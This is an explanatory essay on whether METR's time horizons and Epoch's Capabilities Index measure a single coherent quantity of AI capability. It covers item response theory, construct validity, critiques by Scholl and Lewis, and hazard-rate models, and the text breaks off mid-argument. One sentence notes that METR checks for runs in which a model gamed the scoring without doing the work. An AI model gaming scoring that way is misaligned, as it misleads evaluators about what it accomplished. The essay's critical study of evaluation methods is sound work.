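# Conceptual coherence in measures of AI progress: when one number tracks one quantity across tasks

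## Time horizons, capability indexes and the demand that they measure one thing

Measures of AI progress are meant to show how capable AI systems are, and how quickly they improve, in a form that people can compare across systems and years. The data come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Two summary numbers are meant to capture more than any single benchmark can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model (a trained AI system, such as GPT-5) one score, fitted from its results on many benchmarks on the assumption that a single capability number explains them all.

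A higher time horizon or capability index means more of something only if the measure has conceptual coherence, meaning that all its values express more or less of one quantity. People tend to assume this and read both numbers as they would a temperature, so a model with a four-hour horizon seems to have more of something than a model with a two-hour horizon. But a number can be reported with decimals and error bars and still mix unrelated scores. For example, adding a runner's shoe size to her hundred-metre time gives a repeatable total, but a higher total doesn't mean she has more of any one quantity.

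### Why benchmark scores do not add up

Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, points out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark can distinguish models only while their scores fall between these limits, and most benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models reach the ceiling, within years or even months of release.

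Measuring progress over a long period therefore requires moving from one test to the next, but there is no standard way to convert scores between them. Ten percentage points on FrontierMath are not equivalent to ten on WinoGrande. Averaging doesn't help much, because adding a hard test lowers the average even when no model has changed.

Percentage points aren't comparable even within one test. If 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions are about equally hard, a modest improvement can raise a model's score from 10% to 90%. On a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty, the same improvement might raise the score by five points.

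In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) add that benchmark builders often select tasks that current models fail and people can do, which biases any comparison between models and people. They propose measuring every task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, a scale that is independent of the benchmarks.

### How METR builds a time horizon

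Kwa and colleagues base their measure on how long people take to complete 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, it counts as a one-hour task. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable human timing.

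A task's measured length depends on who is timed doing it. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its estimates, therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The page also treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense has steps that depend on one another, as in debugging a system where each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have seen before.

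Testers then run the AI model on the tasks using a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and manages the loop of actions and results. In the original work, each model attempted each task about eight times; METR's later procedure uses six runs. Testers count each run as a success or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance when a task has a graded score. METR also checks for runs in which the model gamed the scoring without doing the work.

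The last step fits a curve to these results, separately for each AI system:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives the time horizon h and the slope β, which determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the probability of success is 50%.

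For example, a hypothetical model might have log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal to 0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ t), where t is the task length in minutes and h = 60. Each doubling of task length adds 1 to log₂ t, which lowers the log-odds by 0.6.

| Human time of the task | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | +1.4 | about 80% |
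| 30 minutes | +0.6 | about 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | about 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | about 23% |

A "one-hour" model of this kind fails about a third of half-hour tasks and completes nearly a quarter of four-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds, which helps explain why METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would require a great many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could greatly change the result.

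The slope can also change which model ranks higher. A second model with a 50% horizon of 45 minutes and a slope of 1.2 would be the weaker of the two by that measure. But it would complete about 87% of 15-minute tasks, against 77% for the first model, and its 80% horizon would be about 20 minutes. Which model counts as more capable therefore depends on the success rate chosen, so a single horizon summarizes two fitted numbers.

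A 50% time horizon does not imply an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length determined most of those outcomes. The horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

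With this method, Kwa and colleagues estimated time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025), with the frontier horizon doubling about every 207 days. They trusted the trend more than any single value. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a sample that happens to include easier tasks raises every model's horizon together but barely changes the slope of the trend.

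METR's fit treats the time people take to complete each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the uncertainty in those times in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well.

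### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI does without the stopwatch. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes it as a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. In the form that Ho and colleagues published, the formula is

score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

Each model has a single capability value that applies to every benchmark, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's questions range in difficulty. When the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

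The paper's estimates put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of about 18%, 49% and 84%.

None of these quantities is known in advance. A computer starts from neutral values and adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because some models have taken more than one test. If one model has taken only an old test and another only a new one, their scores can't be compared on their own. The results of models that have taken both tests show how much harder the new one is, which puts the first two models on the same scale. For this reason Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

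Benchmark scores alone don't determine the zero point or unit of the capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 by convention, and the public index rescales the result to a different range. So GPT-5's capability of 2.65 has no meaning by itself. They suggest interpreting differences by comparing them with the gaps between familiar models. For example, the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also offer a conversion into time horizons, though they call it fairly speculative.

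They write that their central assumption, that one number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, is "of course not the case", and that they adopted it for simplicity, to see whether the plainest version would give informative results. The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes its questions count double without adding any information about the models.

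### Item response theory and construct validity

Both formulas are based on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing. The models use test takers' successes and failures to estimate each taker's ability and the difficulty of each item, which is a single question or task. They estimate both together because an item that only strong takers pass must be hard, and a taker who passes hard items must be strong. Applied to AI, IRT infers each task's latent difficulty, or how hard it is for AI systems, from which systems succeed at it, not from how long it takes humans.

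| | Time horizon | ECI, as published in 2025 | Standard IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Pass or fail on single tasks | Average scores on whole benchmarks | Pass or fail on single items |
| Source of difficulty | Human time | Inferred from models' scores | Inferred from takers' results |
| The slope belongs to | The AI system | The benchmark | The item |
| Unit | Minutes and hours | Fixed by convention | Fixed by convention |

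The row on slopes implies that the two formulas differ in how they rank models. Under the ECI formula, a model with higher capability should beat a model with lower capability on every benchmark. The time-horizon formula allows two models' curves to cross, as in the example above, so the ECI's assumption about how models rank is stricter. The time horizon relies on a different strict assumption, that the time tasks take people correctly orders them by difficulty for machines.

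An item response theory (IRT) model with one ability parameter gives each test-taker a single score even if the test measures several abilities. On an exam that is half vocabulary and half arithmetic, for example, each pupil's score blends the two skills in proportions that depend on the mix of questions. Judging whether the score measures one quantity requires checking how well it accounts for the pattern of passes and failures, and whether it stays similar when the questions change.

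This is part of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it measures. Validity differs from precision: a bathroom scale that gives the same reading ten times in a row is precise, but it would still be a bad measure of fitness. Kwa and colleagues offer the time horizon as an intuitive measure of real-world capability compared with people, which is a much larger claim than "success on these 170 tasks, sorted by human time". Construct validity requires conceptual coherence, because a number that doesn't track any one quantity can't track the intended one.

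In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) recommends reading METR's time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that bear on their construct validity, especially as the task suites grow to include longer tasks.

### Where the two measures stood in late 2026

In early 2026, time horizons still looked like ordinary measurements. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January podcast episode with one of the method's developers, gave the example that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The same month, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the revised estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

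Models then began to succeed at too many of the tasks for their time horizons to be measured precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said she did not take the specific number literally. Locating the curve's midpoint requires enough tasks that the model fails, but METR had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. The top of the interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which amounts to over a year of progress at a doubling every four months.

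On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using. On 20 November it published a broader assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. For instance, when asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

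The ECI has no comparable upper limit, as long as people keep adding harder benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the autumn of 2026. By mid-November two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places.

Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a fit that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a weakness in the new method. A logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability unless someone first lowers it slightly, and the size of that reduction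 affects the index. Saturation is a problem for both time horizons and the index in much the same way, because a model that passes nearly everything leaves little evidence of how much more it could do.

### Five questions about coherence

Whether either number measures one thing is too broad a question to test directly. It comes apart into five narrower ones.

1. **Is there one dimension?** If a single capability lies behind the scores, models should line up in roughly the same order whatever the task. The ECI assumes so. Yet when Lee split the index by subject, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A gap that size may be a wrinkle on one dimension or a sign of several.

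2. **Does human time track it?** Tasks that take people longer would have to be harder for AI systems, and for reasons that hold in general. This is the time horizon's special burden, and critics such as Adam Scholl object to stating difficulty in hours in the first place.

3. **Are equal steps equal?** Talk of steady or accelerating progress assumes that a doubling means the same at every point of the scale, or that five ECI points do. Fithian finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

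4. **Does the scale hold across domains and over time?** METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so "a two-hour model" is shorthand for two hours on a particular kind of software work. Both measures also keep replacing their tests, and a score from 2026 rests on different tasks from a score from 2023.

5. **Does it predict anything outside itself?** A number that reflects a real quantity should help to forecast results that played no part in its making. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks at Epoch, none met the organisation's standard for an employee, and that included the two at the top of its own index. The ECI could still have ranked the six correctly, which is a weaker kind of success than telling an employer what they can do.

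## Can the difficulty of a task be stated in hours?

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people and treats that ranking as their order of difficulty for machines. David Rein, who helped develop the method, told the AXRP podcast that its main novelty is a "unified metric" for very different benchmarks, from language tests of the 2010s that take people a few seconds to software tasks that take them hours. Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that difficulty has a common unit.

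### Scholl's argument

People are the only clear example of capable agents so far, so Scholl proposes that any measure of agency, the ability to pursue goals effectively, should help describe how people differ. Isaac Newton and James Watt were unusually productive in science and engineering, respectively, but Scholl can't think of a meaningful sense in which their minds had longer time horizons. An ordinary physicist of Newton's day with twice as many years to work would probably not have found half of what Newton found. Newton could do things that others couldn't do at all, and it isn't obvious how a scale of durations could represent that difference.

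One reader replied that a good measure of AI could fail this check, because AI systems may have different limits from people. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, limits much of human thought and explains much of the variation in people's test scores. Aliens with vastly larger working memories might still differ in working memory, but those differences would hardly affect their performance, because something else would limit it. Scholl agreed that a good measure need not pass the check, but defended it as a sanity check while nearly all evidence about agents comes from people.

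If AI systems have different bottlenecks from people, there is less reason to expect that the tasks that take people longer are the ones AI systems fail. The reply is therefore a better defence of the ECI, which infers difficulty from AI results alone, than of the time horizon, which measures difficulty in human time.

Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematics of communication, and Roald Amundsen took about three to traverse the Northwest Passage. It would be odd to conclude from this that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard, and nearly as odd to conclude that it was less hard at all. Scholl grants that difficulty often rises with time if all else is equal, but says all else rarely is, because tasks are hard in different ways. Shovelling a canal across Mexico alone would be physically hard, factoring the first trillion digits of π computationally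 hard, and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine interpersonally hard. Discovering the laws of electromagnetism was scientifically hard. Hours can serve as a common unit only if an hour's worth of one kind of task, such as persuasion, is about as hard for an AI system as an hour's worth of another, such as calculation.

METR's conventions deal with some of these cases. METR counts a job that many people could split as a short task repeated many times, which excludes the canal and probably the digits of π. It also counts only the time people spend working on a task, whereas calendar years include waiting and other work. These conventions don't resolve the cases of persuasion and discovery, where the time a person needs depends heavily on what they already know. Another of Scholl's readers illustrated the general point with competition mathematics, where many problems are easy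 for someone who has the right technique and very hard for someone who doesn't. Human time therefore partly reflects what the people METR timed knew, which differs from what AI systems know.

*Where's my ten minute AGI* gave examples from 2025 in which human time understated or overstated how hard a task was for AI. The tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, took people a median of about 112 seconds, yet the best AI systems of the time completed little more than 40% of them, against about 73% for people. But AI systems could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

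The argument matters most for forecasts. METR and others have extended the trend in horizons to estimate when AI might automate much of AI research or be able to cause a catastrophe. Scholl objects that this works only if simple and transformative skills lie on one continuum, so that progress on the simple ones is also progress towards the transformative ones. AI systems will presumably learn to use a cursor before they learn to improve themselves, just as people built canoes before spaceships, but knowing when people first built canoes would be very little help in predicting when they would build spaceships.

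Scholl adds that the designers of METR's tasks could specify them exactly and check the answers automatically, which is not possible for many important problems. Anyone who can do this already knows what a solution must look like, which tends to make a problem easier. Exact specifications and automatic checks also let AI companies train on similar problems, so benchmarks may be biased towards the skills that current systems have been trained on most.

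### A trend without a theory

A defender of the time horizon can accept most of this and still trust the trend. One commenter on the essay compared it to scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a language model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, data and computing power. No first principle explains why models with lower prediction error also do better on such a wide range of practical tasks, but they do. Horizons might likewise keep growing exponentially even if no one can say what they measure. Scholl replied that scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that it's unclear how even they should constrain forecasts of transformative AI.

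The comparison is a fair defence of the trend within the observed range. It is much less help beyond that range, because we cannot tell where a regularity will stop without knowing its cause.

Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, took a similarly empirical approach in a January 2026 note for METR. He stands by the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, and by its straight-line extrapolation to a horizon of one month (167 working hours) in 2030. He puts much less weight on any model's exact horizon. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

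Timing errors that would make a single value useless can have little effect on the slope. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the researchers' timings drifted steadily until the longest tasks were off by a factor of two, the scale would stretch or shrink by only one doubling in 13. However, Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error there could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The extrapolated date for reaching 167 hours is also less certain than the slope. At the end of 2025, METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, only about five doublings short of 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, the trend would reach 167 hours in late 2028.

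Kwa concedes much of Scholl's case in the same note. Horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know why. He also considers the meaning of very long horizons unsettled. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so it can't tell from its data which reading is right. Shannon's and Amundsen's achievements took about three years, which is beyond anything METR has measured.

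Scholl accepts that an incoherent measure can still predict. Scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract visual puzzles, correlate with abilities that seem to have little to do with the puzzles. The track record of time horizons would have to show that they predict as well. A mechanism that explained why the time a task takes a human should affect how hard it is for a machine would answer the conceptual objection more directly than a track record.

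### Hours as exposure to failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes such a mechanism. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and an AI system runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human time. Its chance of success then halves with each further stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

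chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon, which on this model is the system's half-life.

If the model is right, hours are a real unit of difficulty for a given system. Every hour adds the same risk wherever it falls, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks in a row, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This explains why an AI that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, since a 50% chance of finishing one day's work means only a 25% chance of finishing two. In the model, halving the failure rate also doubles the horizon at every level of reliability, which explains why 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace.

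Ord claims only that the model roughly fits METR's tasks, and leaves open whether it applies to others. It would cover Scholl's examples only if the risk per hour were the same for exploration as for mathematics.

Under the model, an 80% chance of success requires 0.5^(t/h) = 0.8, which gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every system. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated the two horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon across models, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, all below the predicted value.

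The constant-failure-rate model fits people worse than it fits AI systems. People succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours). Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data combine people of different ability.

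In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model of survival times in which an extra parameter, k, controls how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant when k is 1, falls during the task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

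The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% point. The table shows the values for a hypothetical AI system with a 50% horizon of one hour. METR's curve has the same slope here as in the earlier example.

| | Half-life model | METR's logistic curve | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
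| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 18 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Chance of success on a four-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |

The logistic and Weibull curves give nearly the same result for the four-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of six. In the fits that Ord discusses, the horizons differ by a factor of twenty, even though one curve fits the data only slightly better than the other. If his revised view is correct, hours are also not additive, because the last hour of a long task carries less risk than the first.

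### Why fitted 80% horizons are weak evidence

METR's ratio of about a fifth may not be evidence against a constant failure rate, because METR reads the 80% and 50% horizons off the same fitted curve, which has only a midpoint and a slope to adjust. As Kwa's note explains, when a model starts to succeed at more very long tasks, the extra successes flatten the whole curve and can lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. The estimates also depend on whether tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used an item response model that allows this and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude.

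Differences between tasks can also make a constant failure rate look like a declining one, a possibility that Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper. If an AI system had a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the other half, its overall success rate would fall to 80% at about 7 minutes and to 50% at about 34 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. Among longer tasks, nearly all the successes would come from the tasks with the four-hour half-life, so the failure rate would seem to drop even though it is constant within every task.

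*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon that is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced exactly the same curve, and so could tasks on which the risk rises as the work goes on. METR's ratios meet this condition, so at most they count against the simplest half-life model, in which every task carries the same risk per minute. For the same reason, the Weibull fits don't establish that risk declines within a task.

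### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times gives better evidence. If length alone determined the chance of success, and runs were independent, six runs of a task at a model's 50% horizon would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Agreement is much more common for tasks far from the horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, under the same assumptions, about 60% of the sets of runs in METR's data should have been unanimous, but 83% were. Much of the outcome must therefore depend on stable features of the particular task and model that human time doesn't capture.

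Zhao uses the agreement between runs to test whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour version of it, even if the rate differs between tasks. The horizon for two successes should then be half the horizon for one. If it is less than half, that would indicate that the risk falls during the task, and if it is more than half, that the risk rises.

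Zhao found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the declining side. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, every interval lay on the rising side when the comparison used runs from different batches. Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which Zhao cites, also suggests a rising rate. The horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant rate would make it four times shorter.

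The evidence for rising risk is uncertain. In METR's newer data, the comparison between batches was possible for five leading models and favoured rising risk for three. When Zhao used only tasks with actual human timings, and all pairs of runs, the result held for none of ten models. The method also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

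Even a secure result would have two possible explanations. Errors might compound as an AI system works through a task, or longer tasks might be harder for AI than the extra human time suggests, with the risk of failure staying constant within each task. METR's data can't separate the two because METR never observes the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests separating them by cutting one long task into nested portions and running each portion many times.

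### Horizons as a record of training data

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, keeps much of Ord's arithmetic but argues that time horizons mostly reflect how many requirements a task has, rather than time itself. Each requirement takes a person some time, so longer tasks have more of them, and human time is a noisy count of requirements. An AI system fails a task when it can't meet one of them. A system that can meet 98% of the requirements in a domain has an even chance of completing a task with about 34 of them. If it learns to meet 99%, that number doubles to about 69.

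Sourbut's best guess is that the share of unmet requirements shrinks because developers have trained models on exponentially growing amounts of data. If the share falls as a power of the amount of data, horizons grow exponentially. For example, if ten times as much data halved the share, a tenfold increase in data each year would double horizons each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead links the growth of horizons to the growth of computing power, and projects substantial delays in some cases if that growth slows.

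The data account fits the unanimous runs better than a fixed risk per minute does, since a system that lacks a skill will lack it on every attempt. But Sourbut acknowledges that the account doesn't easily explain why models do better when they have longer to reason. It also relies on a power law that is itself an observed regularity, so the explanation goes only one level deeper.

On this account, hours would track how much of a domain's work a system has learned to do, but they would not track one quantity across domains. Sourbut expects heavy training in software and mathematics to transfer little to interpersonal skills or medical discovery, which is close to Scholl's doubt about a single continuum. A horizon could even rise through very narrow training. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time.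 Those tasks were about cybersecurity and machine-learning training, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by collecting many problems in these subjects and training on them.

### Which parts of the objection evidence can settle

Part of Scholl's objection is about what "hard" means. No experiment will show whether discovering information theory was harder than traversing the Northwest Passage until people agree on what "harder" means. METR needs only that human time predicts which tasks AI systems fail, and does so in much the same way across all the tasks a claim covers. For a claim about software engineering, that relationship has to hold across a much narrower range of tasks than for a claim about AI in general.

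Nguyen and Fithian give a checklist that turns this need into separate conditions:

- The tasks represent the real work that people care about.
- One ability number per AI system and one difficulty number per task describe the results well.
- Human time means the same thing on every task, and researchers measure it well or allow for the error.
- Human time predicts how hard tasks are for AI systems.
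- The relation between human time and difficulty is the same at every length, or researchers can correct for the differences.

In their own analysis, they take the first three for granted and test the last two. Scholl mostly doubts the first three, but much of what he says about them can also be tested. If physical, interpersonal and scientific difficulty share no unit, AI systems should succeed at very different rates on tasks that take people equally long but differ in kind. If simple and advanced skills don't lie on a common continuum, models that improve at simple tasks should often fail to improve at advanced ones. Researchers can check both predictions for any skill that some AI systems already have and others lack. They can't yet check them for the transformative skills that worry Scholl most, because there are no results until a system acquires those skills, and by then a forecast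 of their arrival is no longer useful.

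## What kind of scale a capability number is

Even if the time a task takes humans predicted exactly which tasks AI systems fail, it would only rank the tasks and the systems, without showing how far apart they are. People who say that progress is accelerating, or that one model is twice as capable as another, are comparing those distances. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent properties of things, classifies scales by which comparisons they support.

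### Order, distance and zero

An unmarked thermometer can show that one bath is hotter than another, because its liquid rises higher in the hotter bath. Any numbers that rise with the liquid would record this equally well, so they form only an ordinal scale. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. The increase from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the increase from 20°C to 30°C, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit (50 to 68, then 68 to 86). But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios need a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has. That makes it a ratio scale, so 400 K is twice as hot as 200 K.

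| Scale | Changes that leave its meaning intact | Example | Claim about AI it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Unmarked tube | "B is more capable than A" |
| Interval | Moving the zero or changing the unit | Celsius | "Progress is accelerating" |
| Ratio | Changing the unit | Kelvin | "B is twice as capable as A" |

"Exponential" progress can mean that each year's gain is double the previous year's, which requires only an interval scale, or that capability itself doubles every seven months, which also requires a true zero.

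Suppose the best model's time horizon is one hour, then two, four and eight hours in successive years. Progress is accelerating if we measure it in hours, since the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady if we measure it in doublings, since the gain is one every year. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so we can't use the ranking to choose between the scales.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the freezing and boiling points of water as familiar reference points for building a scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI's reference points are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch sets at 130, and GPT-5, at 150. Two reference points fix a scale's zero and its unit, but they don't make the degrees in between equal. Two thermometers that give the same readings at freezing and boiling can still differ at 50°C.

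### Minutes of human time as units of capability

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argued that no current measure of AI is an interval scale of capability. He distinguishes the link between a reading and the quantity it measures from the link between that quantity and what people care about. Loose links are enough to rank people. If you score higher than I do on a maths test, you are probably better at maths. But for equal differences in the reading to correspond to equal differences in what people care about, both links have to be almost as tight as laws of nature. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But speed is only loosely related to how good a footballer is, so we can't conclude that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better.

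The time horizon has the same difficulty at the second link. Human time is measured on a ratio scale, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour one. It doesn't follow that a model with a four-hour horizon has twice the capability of one with a two-hour horizon, or that going from two hours to four is twice the gain in capability of going from one to two.

Lewis's main example is the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizons he gives as 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability (426 minutes) than all AI research up to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). Adding a constant to the scale wouldn't help, because the differences would stay the same. Measured in doublings of the horizon, the update added about 1.3, compared with roughly 13 from GPT-2's two-second horizon to Opus 4.5.

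The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. At the bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, the step would be only about 25 minutes, and Lewis notes that on 80% horizons the update is only 40% as large as everything before it. But he finds a similar result where the estimates are less uncertain: the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than everything up to Opus 4.1, at both success rates. If a quantity more than doubles at each release, each increase will be larger than the entire previous total. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd for capability must reject the idea that capability is proportional to hours.

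Lewis also offers a reason why hours might exaggerate. The time a person needs may itself grow exponentially with difficulty:

time needed ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

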